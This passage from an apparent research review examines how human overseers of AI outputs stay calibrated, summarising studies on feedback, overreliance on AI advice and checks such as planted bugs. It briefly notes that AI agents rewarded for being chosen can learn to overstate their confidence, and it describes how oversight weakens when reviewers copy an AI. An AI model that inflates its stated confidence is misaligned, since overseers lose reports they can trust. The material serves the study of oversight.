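Two overseers who are both overconfident by 10 points on average may need different advice. One may be 10 points too confident about every kind of output, while the other is calibrated on most outputs but 50 points too confident about database code, which makes up a fifth of the work. An ordinary program could find the problem with database code only if someone had labeled the outputs by type. A language model could read the outputs, group them itself, and ask the overseer what they checked before approving the database code.

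Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Capture-Calibrate-Coach*, describe a system that adapts its advice to each student:

1. A language model reads a student's written reflections and lists the concepts the student claims to understand or not to understand.
2. Another model estimates what the student believes about concepts the reflections leave out.
3. A program compares these beliefs with the student's test answers and assigns the student to one of five groups, such as "overconfident" or "underconfident".
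4. A language model writes advice suited to that group.

The program relies partly on two figures. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that concern concepts the student claimed to know. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that concern concepts the student admitted not knowing. Together they can reveal a problem that can't be seen from average confidence. If an overseer approves 100 outputs with 95% confidence in each, and 95 are correct, the overseer is perfectly calibrated and has a sensitivity of 100%. But specificity is zero, because the overseer doubted none of the five wrong outputs. The program has a group for students similar to this overseer, who do well but claim to know almost everything. In a user study, 47 people responded well to the feedback, but the study did not test whether it made anyone better calibrated.

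A language model can also describe patterns that aren't real. Suppose an overseer has a 10% error rate on every kind of task, and the record covers ten kinds of task with ten judgments each. There is about a 52% chance that at least one kind will have three or more errors by luck alone, and a model asked to find the overseer's weak spot could easily write a convincing paragraph about it. An organization can reduce this risk by having an ordinary program check which patterns are larger than chance would explain, and letting the language model describe only those.

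### Telling people about their typical errors

*Debiasing judgmental decisions by providing individual error pattern feedback* (Balla and Setzer, 2025) tested a system meant to warn business experts about their biases, but the participants were 97 university students. A program calculated the feedback without a language model. Each student estimated 15 quantities, such as the population of a country or the length of a river, and gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer. Then 51 students saw their average percentage error, the right answers, and which of their ranges had contained the answer, while the other 46 saw a blank page. All the students then answered 15 new questions.

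| Share of students, on the new questions | Feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias moved in the right direction | 82.4% | 54.3% |
| Average size of errors fell | 64.7% | 52.2% |
| Ranges widened (only students whose ranges had missed most answers) | 68.3% | 34.3% |

The difference in the size of errors was not statistically significant, partly because some students overcorrected. In another experiment with 61 people and different questions, errors fell for 75.0% of people with feedback and 44.8% without it, a significant difference, but the result for ranges was not replicated. The evidence is therefore stronger that feedback corrects a consistent over- or underestimate than that it reduces overconfidence. People can easily widen their ranges, as the analysts' course showed, and Balla and Setzer do not report how often the new ranges contained the answer.

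Students with feedback did better than a formula that corrected each person's later estimates using their earlier average error. The formula reduced the size of errors for only 26.1% of the students in the comparison group. Balla and Setzer attribute the advantage of feedback to people applying it selectively, for instance by correcting their population estimates more than their mountain heights. That is plausible, but the formula was easy to beat. Twice as many of the same students improved with no correction, and one or two wild guesses can dominate an average taken over 15 percentage errors. The result is therefore weak evidence against correcting overseers' probabilities by formula.

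### Feedback on essays and exam answers

*Self-assessment accuracy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Liebenow, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which a language model wrote the feedback. In the experiment, 459 upper secondary students wrote an argumentative essay in English, a foreign language for them, and assessed their own performance. They then revised the essay and assessed themselves again. Before revising, a randomly chosen group received comments on the first draft from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model than today's. The rest revised without comments.

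On average, the feedback did not significantly change how accurately students assessed themselves. Its effect depended on their initial accuracy, which is different from how well they wrote. Among students who had misjudged their first drafts, those with feedback improved more than those without it. Students who had judged their first drafts accurately became less accurate after feedback.

The evidence that feedback helped inaccurate students is stronger, because the researchers compared them with students who were similarly inaccurate at the start and received no feedback. The evidence that it harmed accurate students comes from an exploratory analysis. Some of that apparent harm is probably chance, since people whose first self-assessment is very accurate by chance will tend to be less accurate the next time. But it fits the earlier finding that feedback can harm people who are already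 well calibrated.

The comments were about the essay, so students had to infer its quality from them and then judge how much the revision had helped. A student who fixed every problem the model mentioned might conclude that the essay was now excellent, much as Stone and Opel's students became overconfident after an art history lecture.

*How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams* (Ahmad, Karger and Ravi, 2025) tested comments that took students' confidence into account. In a biology course with 1,002 students, participants took practice exams and had to give their confidence and a written explanation for every answer. The researchers compared three kinds of feedback, assigned at random: whether the answer was right, links to the textbook, and comments from GPT-4o. GPT-4o received the student's answer, explanation and confidence, along with the correct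 answer. The researchers instructed it to point out inconsistencies to students who were confident but wrong, and to build up the confidence of students who were right but unsure.

The kind of feedback made no significant difference to scores on any of three midterm exams. Students reported that stating their confidence and reasons changed how they approached the real exams. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that requiring this may matter more than sophisticated feedback, but every group had to do it, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. In a survey, 82.1% of respondents said they felt more confident about the topics they had practiced, but this improves calibration only if their earlier confidence was too low for what they now knew.

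A smaller trial did find a benefit for calibration. In *Learning Behaviors Mediate the Effect of AI-powered Support for Metacognitive Calibration*, Lee, Stinar and colleagues (2025) gave some of 133 participants a tool that trains students to predict their own learning. Among overconfident students, calibration improved by 4.1% more with the tool than without it, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049). The researchers call the tool AI-powered, but its feedback may not have been written by a language model.

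### Feedback on how people use AI

Feedback on habits is much easier to produce than a personal score because nobody has to know the right answers. It only requires a log of what the overseer opened, ran or asked. For example, an overseer could receive a note that they had approved six code changes in a row without running any of them.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for this kind of feedback. In August 2026, 704 people in the United Kingdom practiced fraction arithmetic on ten problems and then solved six more without AI. During practice, four of the five randomly assigned groups could use an AI assistant, which gave hints by default and full answers only on request. After each practice problem, two of these groups read a short note about their use of the assistant. The researchers also tested a reward that gave people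 fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help.

A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote each note from the participant's own record, following a structure the researchers had fixed in advance. Each note described how the person had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding. According to the model's instructions, a note to someone who had requested the solution could say that "the practice on this one was reading it rather than doing it". The model was not allowed to praise, criticize or tell people what to do, because the researchers wanted to see what people would choose for themselves. It was also not allowed to comment on whether answers were right, and the researchers did not give it that information.

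| Group | Practice problems with a full-answer request | Score on the unaided test | Actual minus predicted score, out of 6 | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% | +0.93 | 0.75 |
| AI only | 18% | 62% | +0.53 | 0.70 |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% | +0.60 | 0.75 |
| AI with reward | 15% | 58% | +0.68 | 0.76 |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% | +0.55 | 0.72 |

The feedback roughly halved the odds that a participant would request a full answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half (1.51). Requests fell and test scores rose by about 5 percentage points each. The reward did not significantly affect either outcome.

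The improvement on the test is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, 0.98 to 2.33, includes the possibility of no effect, although the result was significant on the researchers' planned one-sided test. People who received feedback without the reward also scored only 2 points higher than those who practiced without AI.

The notes seem to have worked mainly by interrupting the habit of requesting full answers. About the same share of people requested at least one full answer with feedback alone (38%) as with AI only (39%). But after requesting one, people who received notes requested another on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people who received no notes. Similar notes might help an overseer who has started approving outputs without checking them.

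Calibration did not improve detectably. The groups did not differ significantly in how well people predicted their test scores, or in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (measured by AUROC). This is only weak evidence that written feedback on calibration doesn't help, because the model didn't know which answers were right, so it could not tell people whether they were over- or underconfident. The measurements were also rough, because the test had only six problems. The researchers could calculate an AUROC for only 401 of the 704 participants, since the rest got every problem right or every problem wrong.

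Maier and colleagues compared personal notes with no notes, so the experiment can't show whether a language model was necessary. Each note came with a simple chart showing how much of the work the assistant had done. That chart alone, or a fixed sentence about the last request, might have worked just as well.

A small study of a statistics course hints that better habits might also improve self-assessment. *Beyond Access* (Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues, 2026) analyzes results from 37 students at the University of Tehran. Some practiced without AI, some used GPT-4o mini freely, and some used it after training in how to ask for reasoning and hints instead of answers. The researchers provided the training, and the model did not give feedback on the students' self-assessments.

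On the last topic, students in the guided group rated their understanding 1 point below their quiz score on average, on a 100-point scale. Students with unrestricted AI rated it 14 points too low, and those without AI rated it 17 points too high. But on the two previous topics, the guided group's average rating was no closer to its quiz scores than the no-AI group's was. The researchers did not assign students at random, and they moved four students between groups based on how those students had actually used the AI. They describe the calibration results as exploratory.

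### Coaches that interrupt too often

A coach sometimes helps most by staying silent. For example, an overseer halfway through tracing a bug may lose their place if a model asks how confident they are. In *MetaCLASS*, Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2026) tested whether language models can tell when to stay silent. They used GPT-5.1 to generate 1,015 conversations between a coach and simulated students working on math problems. A plan for each conversation assigned the coach one of 11 moves at every turn, such as asking about the student's goal, pointing out an inconsistency, or saying nothing. Nine open-weight models then had to predict the coach's next move.

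The plans called for silence in 41.7% of turns, but the models chose it in only 6.6% of those turns. The best model matched the plan 43.2% of the time on the easiest set of problems and 29.6% on the hardest. This works out to about 39% over all turns, so a coach that never spoke would have matched the plans slightly more often.

The plans may not be good coaching, because a language model generated them from educational theory and no real student tried them. The strongest current models might also do better than the nine tested. But overseers would probably stop reading the comments if there were too many. Instead of letting the model decide when to comment, an organization could send notes at fixed intervals, or only when a program detects a clear pattern.

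Overseers might also be wary of a model's comments. In *Quality counts?*, 173 university students rated a feedback provider as less trustworthy when it was labeled a language model instead of an educator. However, they rated high-quality feedback above low-quality feedback under either label.

### What a direct test would need

According to *Beyond Awareness* (2025), researchers have seldom studied how to tailor AI support to people's confidence in themselves. The nearest experiments each lack something that a direct test of written calibration feedback for overseers would need:

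| Study | Did a language model write the feedback? | Was it about the accuracy of people's own judgments? | Were people judging AI output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liebenow and colleagues | Yes | No, about their essays | No |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Yes | Partly, about exam answers and the confidence in them | No |
| Maier and colleagues | Yes | No, about their use of AI | No |
| Balla and Setzer | No | Yes | No |
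| Li and Steyvers | No | Yes | Yes |

Li and Steyvers studied the task closest to the overseer's, but their participants learned from outcome feedback, and the participants in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* learned from displayed probabilities.

Combining these results can't replace a direct test. Written notes changed how people used AI, and numerical feedback has sometimes reduced overconfidence, but written notes about overconfidence might do neither. Martin and Mandel's overconfidence figures, for example, did not improve calibration. A language model might help by explaining such a figure, or it might only restate the number in more words.

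A direct test could randomly assign overseers to receive no feedback, a score with a calibration graph, or the same score and graph with a note from a language model. Comparing the last two groups would show what the note adds. A fourth group could receive notes based on someone else's record. If they improved as much as those whose notes used their own record, the benefit would come from general advice and not from the model's analysis of each person.

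Every overseer could judge the same 100 outputs, so experts would need to establish the right answers only once. The final test should be delayed and unaided, with new outputs that range from easy to hard. If overconfidence on that test has a standard deviation of 9 points across overseers, reliably detecting a 3-point benefit from the notes would take about 140 overseers in each group. The researchers should also report results separately for overseers who were well calibrated at the start, because they are the ones the notes might harm.

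## AI opinions during the judgment and the risk of overreliance

An AI system can also give its opinion while an overseer is still deciding. Unlike feedback, which can only improve later judgments, this opinion can change the current one. It can immediately make the overseer more accurate and better calibrated, even if the overseer learns only to copy the AI.

Suppose an overseer working alone judges 65% of outputs correctly, with 75% confidence, while an AI reviewer judges 80% correctly and displays 80% confidence. An overseer who copies the reviewer's verdicts and confidence becomes 80% accurate, with no overconfidence. If the reviewer is later unavailable, the overseer's accuracy drops back to 65%, but their confidence may stay closer to 80% because of confidence alignment. An overseer who copies the reviewer also misses every error the reviewer misses, which matters most if the reviewer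 shares blind spots with the AI that produced the output.

When overseers see the AI's opinion while judging, their calibration score doesn't show whether they are skilled or just following the AI. If someone knows the right answers, two other measures help: overreliance, which is how often people accept the AI's wrong answers, and underreliance, which is how often they reject its right ones. Anything that only makes people more willing to accept advice lowers underreliance but raises overreliance. To lower both, people have to get better at telling good advice from bad.

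### Forecasters with a good assistant and a bad one

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested live help from language models in November 2023. They asked 991 online participants to forecast six numbers, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. Participants had to message their assistant at least once and could then use it as much or as little as they liked.

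One group used GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to forecast like a "superforecaster", a person with an exceptionally accurate record. A second group used the same model, instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group used an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast. The instructions greatly affected GPT-4 Turbo's own forecasts. When the researchers asked it directly about arrivals by sea, its forecast was 20% too high with the superforecaster instructions and 471% too high with the overconfident ones.

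| Participants' average error (lower is better) | All six questions | Without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Good assistant | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Bad assistant | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Over all six questions, the good and bad assistants each cut errors by about a quarter. The bad assistant did this well largely because of one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Many participants gave numbers that were far too low, perhaps because they confused computing power with Bitcoin's price, and the bad assistant's inflated forecasts happened to move their answers closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant did better than the bad one, but the researchers decided to exclude it only after seeing the data.

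Even then, people using the bad assistant beat the control group. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model helps people think, whatever the quality of its forecasts. A forecast that is 50% too high may also be a better starting point than a guess from someone who knows nothing about the subject. The experiment had no group working without AI, so it can't show that either assistant was better than none.

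The bad assistant may have reduced the group's collective accuracy while helping individuals. Without the Bitcoin question, the collective error, measured using medians, was 0.28 with the bad assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.11 with the good assistant. A median partly cancels out people's separate mistakes, but not mistakes they copy from the same source. An organization that has three overseers review each output with the same AI reviewer could therefore lose much of the benefit of having three.

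These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites evidence from the Forecasting Research Institute that AI has been forecasting geopolitical events better than people. Schoenegger and colleagues anticipated this with a comparison to chess, where a person could make a key difference to a computer's play for about ten years, until computers became much stronger than people. Once an AI is better than nearly everyone at a task, copying it is the easiest way to be accurate, so a high score no longer shows that the person contributed anything. The experiment also measured errors in numerical estimates rather than calibration, and it had no unaided test to show whether anyone had learned to forecast.

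### Checking a model's answers by questioning it

Unlike the forecasters, who used AI to help answer a question, an overseer has to decide whether an AI's answer is right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of that task. The paper is about scalable oversight, which looks for ways people can check AI systems more capable than themselves.

In the first study, 192 online participants answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they stated a probability for their answer, asked GPT-3.5 about the question, and then stated a final probability. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had asked it the questions directly beforehand, and it had answered exactly three of each participant's four correctly.

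Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it. (A statistical model fitted to the same data gives 56% and 69%.) But participants would have scored 75% by copying the AI model's original answers.

Participants became more confident in the model's original answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. On average, the odds they gave it rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. Someone who started at 50% would end at about 82% for a right answer and 69% for a wrong one.

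The model's original answer was wrong in 192 cases, one per participant, and participants reached the right answer in 72 of them. In 40 of the 72, they got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from what it told them, or did both. In another 20, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. The model's original answer was right on the other 576 questions, but participants got about 100 of these wrong, a count that follows from their overall accuracy. Participants therefore lost more right answers by questioning the model than they gained.

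Participants' disagreement with the model carried useful information even though acting on it lowered their accuracy, because an overseer can escalate a doubtful answer instead of replacing it. Suppose accepting a wrong answer is as bad as four escalations. Accepting all 768 of the model's answers would then be as bad as escalating all of them. Accepting only the answers that participants ended up agreeing with, and escalating the rest, would be better, equivalent to about 650 escalations.

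Half of the participants read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. These participants were significantly more accurate when the model's original answer was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but it did not improve significantly more than the others' during the conversation. Their final Brier scores were worse (0.376 against 0.329), even though they caught more of the model's errors. Recchia and colleagues explain that participants who saw no arguments trusted the model more, which helped them because the model was usually right.

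### Twenty minutes of research

The second study gave people more time and better tools. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they stated a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and revised their probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final probability. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions GPT-4 had written, which they could research to check its answer.

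The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. The first 67 participants did significantly worse with the list, but the other 39, who had different instructions and could earn $15 for each right answer, did not. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction.

The freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching the questions, even when the answers were wrong. This happened even among those who could earn the bonus. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias. The freelancers may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, whether or not its conclusion was right. GPT-4 may also have erred on questions where the easiest evidence to find is misleading. In that case, the freelancers could have become more confident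 in the wrong answers even if they had researched the questions before seeing GPT-4's answers.

The scores suggest people mostly followed GPT-4. If each person had an independent 74% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. Scores in the group without the list had a standard deviation of only 4 points, which makes sense if most people gave the same answers.

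Ten other people researched the questions without AI. They also averaged 73%, but their scores had a standard deviation of 12 points. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. The researchers did not assign this group at random, and ten people are too few for a firm comparison. Still, the result suggests that seeing an AI's answer first may raise weak reviewers' scores and lower strong reviewers' scores.

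An earlier study, led by Samuel Bowman in 2022, was more encouraging. It found that people working with a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model alone. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed its data on factual questions, they found that participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have succeeded by answering what they already knew and copying the model on everything else. That strategy becomes less useful as models become able to correctly answer nearly every question their users can.

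### Whether better-calibrated people rely on AI more wisely

If overreliance comes partly from people misjudging their own accuracy, calibration training might reduce it. When a person and an AI disagree and both are calibrated, it makes sense to follow whichever is more confident. Overconfident people will ignore good advice, and underconfident people will give up correct answers too easily.

By this reasoning, however, training should reduce underreliance among the overconfident majority and might increase overreliance. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time on a two-choice question but is 80% confident, while a calibrated AI is 70% confident in the other answer. The person keeps their own answer at first, but switches to the AI's after training lowers their confidence to 60%. If the person's and the AI's errors are independent, the AI is right in about 61% of such disagreements, so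 switching improves accuracy, but in the other 39% the person abandons a correct answer.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, first tested whether they could improve people's calibration without AI. In an experiment with 241 participants, people predicted whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year. A control group had no help with calibration, and three groups each used a different method:

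- Before stating their confidence, one group had to name details that pointed to the other answer and the likeliest reason they might be wrong.
- Another group could bet up to ten coins on each answer, which the researchers later converted into a bonus.
- The third group first practiced on 20 cases. After each one, they saw the right answer and whether they had been overconfident, underconfident or neither, and at the end they saw a calibration graph.

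Considering the opposite answer and practicing with feedback both reduced expected calibration error compared with the control group, but betting did not. Considering the opposite was more mentally demanding. All three intervention groups were more accurate than the control group. The control group had the worst calibration, but its members were more likely than those in the two successful groups to think their confidence was appropriate.

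Ma and colleagues then tested the feedback method with live AI advice. The 117 participants made a prediction and stated their confidence, saw the prediction and confidence of an AI that was right 75% of the time, and then made a final decision. Those who had practiced with feedback showed less underreliance and were more accurate, but their overreliance was not significantly lower. They were also more likely to go with the more confident prediction, whether it was their own or the AI's. This helped when the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right, but they made significantly more errors than the other group when the AI was confident and wrong or hesitant and right.

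The benefit may have come partly from extra practice. Only the feedback group saw the right answers to 20 more cases, and its members were already more accurate before seeing the AI's advice. They averaged 78%, compared with the AI's 75%, and the advice did not significantly improve their accuracy. Overreliance was also hard to measure. If the AI was wrong on five of the 20 cases, as in the researchers' first experiment, each participant had only five chances to follow wrong advice.

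Cau and Spano's *Beyond Awareness* tested similar feedback on the same income task, with less encouraging results. All 159 participants first completed 20 cases with feedback. They then completed 20 more either without AI, with AI advice after their own answer, or with AI help that varied with their calibration.

| | No AI | AI advice after own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, feedback phase | 62.3% | 62.9% |
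| Accuracy, main task | 60.4% | 70.3% |
| Participants overconfident by more than 5 points, feedback phase | 42 of 53 | 49 of 53 |
| Participants overconfident by more than 5 points, main task | 44 of 53 | 25 of 53 |

Without AI, participants in Cau and Spano's study were no more accurate or better calibrated after the feedback than during it. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ma and colleagues, who compared people with and without feedback. In Niu and Harvey's inflation experiment, people without feedback became more overconfident over time. The feedback in Cau and Spano's study might have prevented a similar decline in calibration, but they had no comparison group that would have shown this.

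The group that saw the AI's advice after answering improved on both measures, but apparently did so by copying the AI's answers. Among the 49 members of this group who had been overconfident in the feedback phase, final answers matched the AI's 88% of the time. They agreed with 86% of its wrong answers, though that figure includes mistakes they would have made anyway. When they initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 59% of the time. The more often they agreed with the AI, the better calibrated they were. Cau and Spano conclude that agreement with the AI drove most of the improvement.

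Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, found that well-calibrated people gain more from AI advice given while they are making a judgment. They asked 732 participants to estimate the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. A random two-thirds of participants saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of participants working alone.

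Seeing the AI's probabilities raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points on average. Among people who were equally accurate without the AI, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained an extra 1.4 points. People who were poor at the task but well calibrated gained the most, nearly 10 points. More confident people lost more when the AI was right, and less confident people lost more when it was wrong, as one would expect if confidence affects how heavily people weigh advice.

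Caplin and colleagues measured people's calibration but did not try to change it, so the study can't show that training would produce the same gain. Higher accuracy on this task is also not the same as better oversight. Even with the AI's help, 68% of participants did worse than if they had copied all of its answers. People who knew they were weak at the task probably benefited mainly because they were more willing to defer to the AI. Deferring works well for estimating ages, but an overseer who mostly defers won't catch many of the AI's mistakes.

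In two experiments reported in a University of Bath doctoral thesis, *Improving AI-Supported Decision-Making using Calibration Techniques* (2026), three interventions based on different types of feedback improved neither performance nor calibration. The thesis uses "calibration" to mean relying on an algorithm more when it outperforms the user and less when it doesn't.

### When people learn that an AI's confidence is unreliable

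Another approach is to warn people about the AI's miscalibration instead of correcting their confidence in themselves. In the city-photograph experiments by Li, Yang and colleagues, people who learned that an AI was underconfident trusted it less, and their decisions did not improve. An underconfident AI deserves more trust than its stated confidence implies, so they may have taken the disclosure as a sign that the AI was generally unreliable.

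A vague warning encourages this response because it leaves people without a way to adjust the numbers. "This model's 90% answers are right 75% of the time" is more useful to an overseer than "this model's confidence is unreliable", because it gives them a number to compare with their approval threshold. People can also work out the adjustment from experience, as Li and Steyvers's participants did. However, specific guidance doesn't guarantee better results. In *Improving AI-Supported Decision-Making using Calibration Techniques*, two kinds of advice on how to weight an algorithm's recommendations improved how people used the recommendations from case to case, but didn't improve their performance.

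Showing an AI's confidence involves a similar trade-off. In the first experiment by Ma and colleagues, 94 people made income predictions with an AI's advice. Those who also saw its confidence accepted fewer of its wrong answers but rejected more of its right ones, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who saw only the advice.

The confidence AI agents display can also become less reliable if training rewards them for being chosen, because they can learn to overstate it. An organization would therefore need to recheck an agent's stated confidence against its results after each round of such training.

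### Safeguards against copying

None of the safeguards that researchers have tested clearly reduced overreliance and improved overall accuracy at the same time.

| Safeguard | Accepting the AI's wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for both answers (Recchia and colleagues) | Less often | No significant improvement |
| Research questions from the same model (Recchia and colleagues) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
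| Practice with feedback on calibration (Ma and colleagues) | No significant difference | Better |
| Displaying the AI's confidence (Ma and colleagues) | Less often | No significant difference |

Many participants followed wrong AI advice even after recording their own answer and probability before seeing the AI's. This popular safeguard, which is missing from the table, should make people think first and give them an answer to defend. Everyone in both of Recchia and colleagues' studies, in Ma and colleagues' experiments with AI advice, and in Cau and Spano's advice group answered first. Overreliance might have been even worse if they had seen the AI's answer first, but none of these experiments made that comparison cleanly. Cau and Spano cite mixed results from earlier research, in which answering first sometimes improved accuracy mainly because people agreed with the AI more often, including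 when it was wrong.

Recording one's own probability is still worthwhile because it preserves a record of what the overseer thought before the AI influenced them. A personal score can then use that first probability, and the organization can see how often each overseer changes their mind and whether the changes are improvements.

Overseers can't always write their own answer before seeing the AI's, because the AI's answer is what they have to check. An overseer could write down the answer they expect before opening a response to a short factual question, but not before opening a 500-line code change. There, they could read the code, state a probability that it is correct, and only then see the AI's confidence or another model's review. Recchia and colleagues warn that people may be biased even without seeing an AI's opinion, if they can guess what it would be.

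Arguments for both answers are more promising where missed errors are very harmful, since participants who read both sides caught more of the model's mistakes. An overseer of a coding agent could read the best case that a change is safe and the best case that it contains a bug. But the evidence comes from one unplanned comparison, in which each participant saw only one wrong answer. It also doesn't show what would happen if the model were right 97% of the time, when persuasive arguments against correct outputs could lead to many unnecessary escalations.

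Like extra AI graders, a second AI reviewer may add less than it seems to. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions with known outcomes. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, even though each model came from a different company. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because both models' errors depend on the same yes-or-no outcome. But Spiro cites typical correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

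Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters began copying language models after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts on an online platform did move toward what the models would have predicted, but no more than one would expect from people learning what was likely to happen. This is weak evidence against copying, because the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it covered only a few months after the release.

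An organization can check for copying directly by hiding the AI reviewer's opinion on a random sample of outputs. Caplin and colleagues used a similar design, showing the AI's probabilities for only half of the photographs. The outputs judged without the AI's opinion show how accurate and well calibrated an overseer is alone, and comparing them with the rest shows how much the opinion helps.

Planted errors can show whether the overseer adds anything to the AI. Suppose an expert plants 40 bugs in code, and the AI reviewer flags 20 of them and passes the other 20. An overseer who rejects the 20 flagged bugs and only one of the others catches 52.5%, but the reviewer alone would have caught 50%. The overseer has added only one of the 20 bugs that the reviewer missed, and any correct code the overseer rejected counts against that gain.
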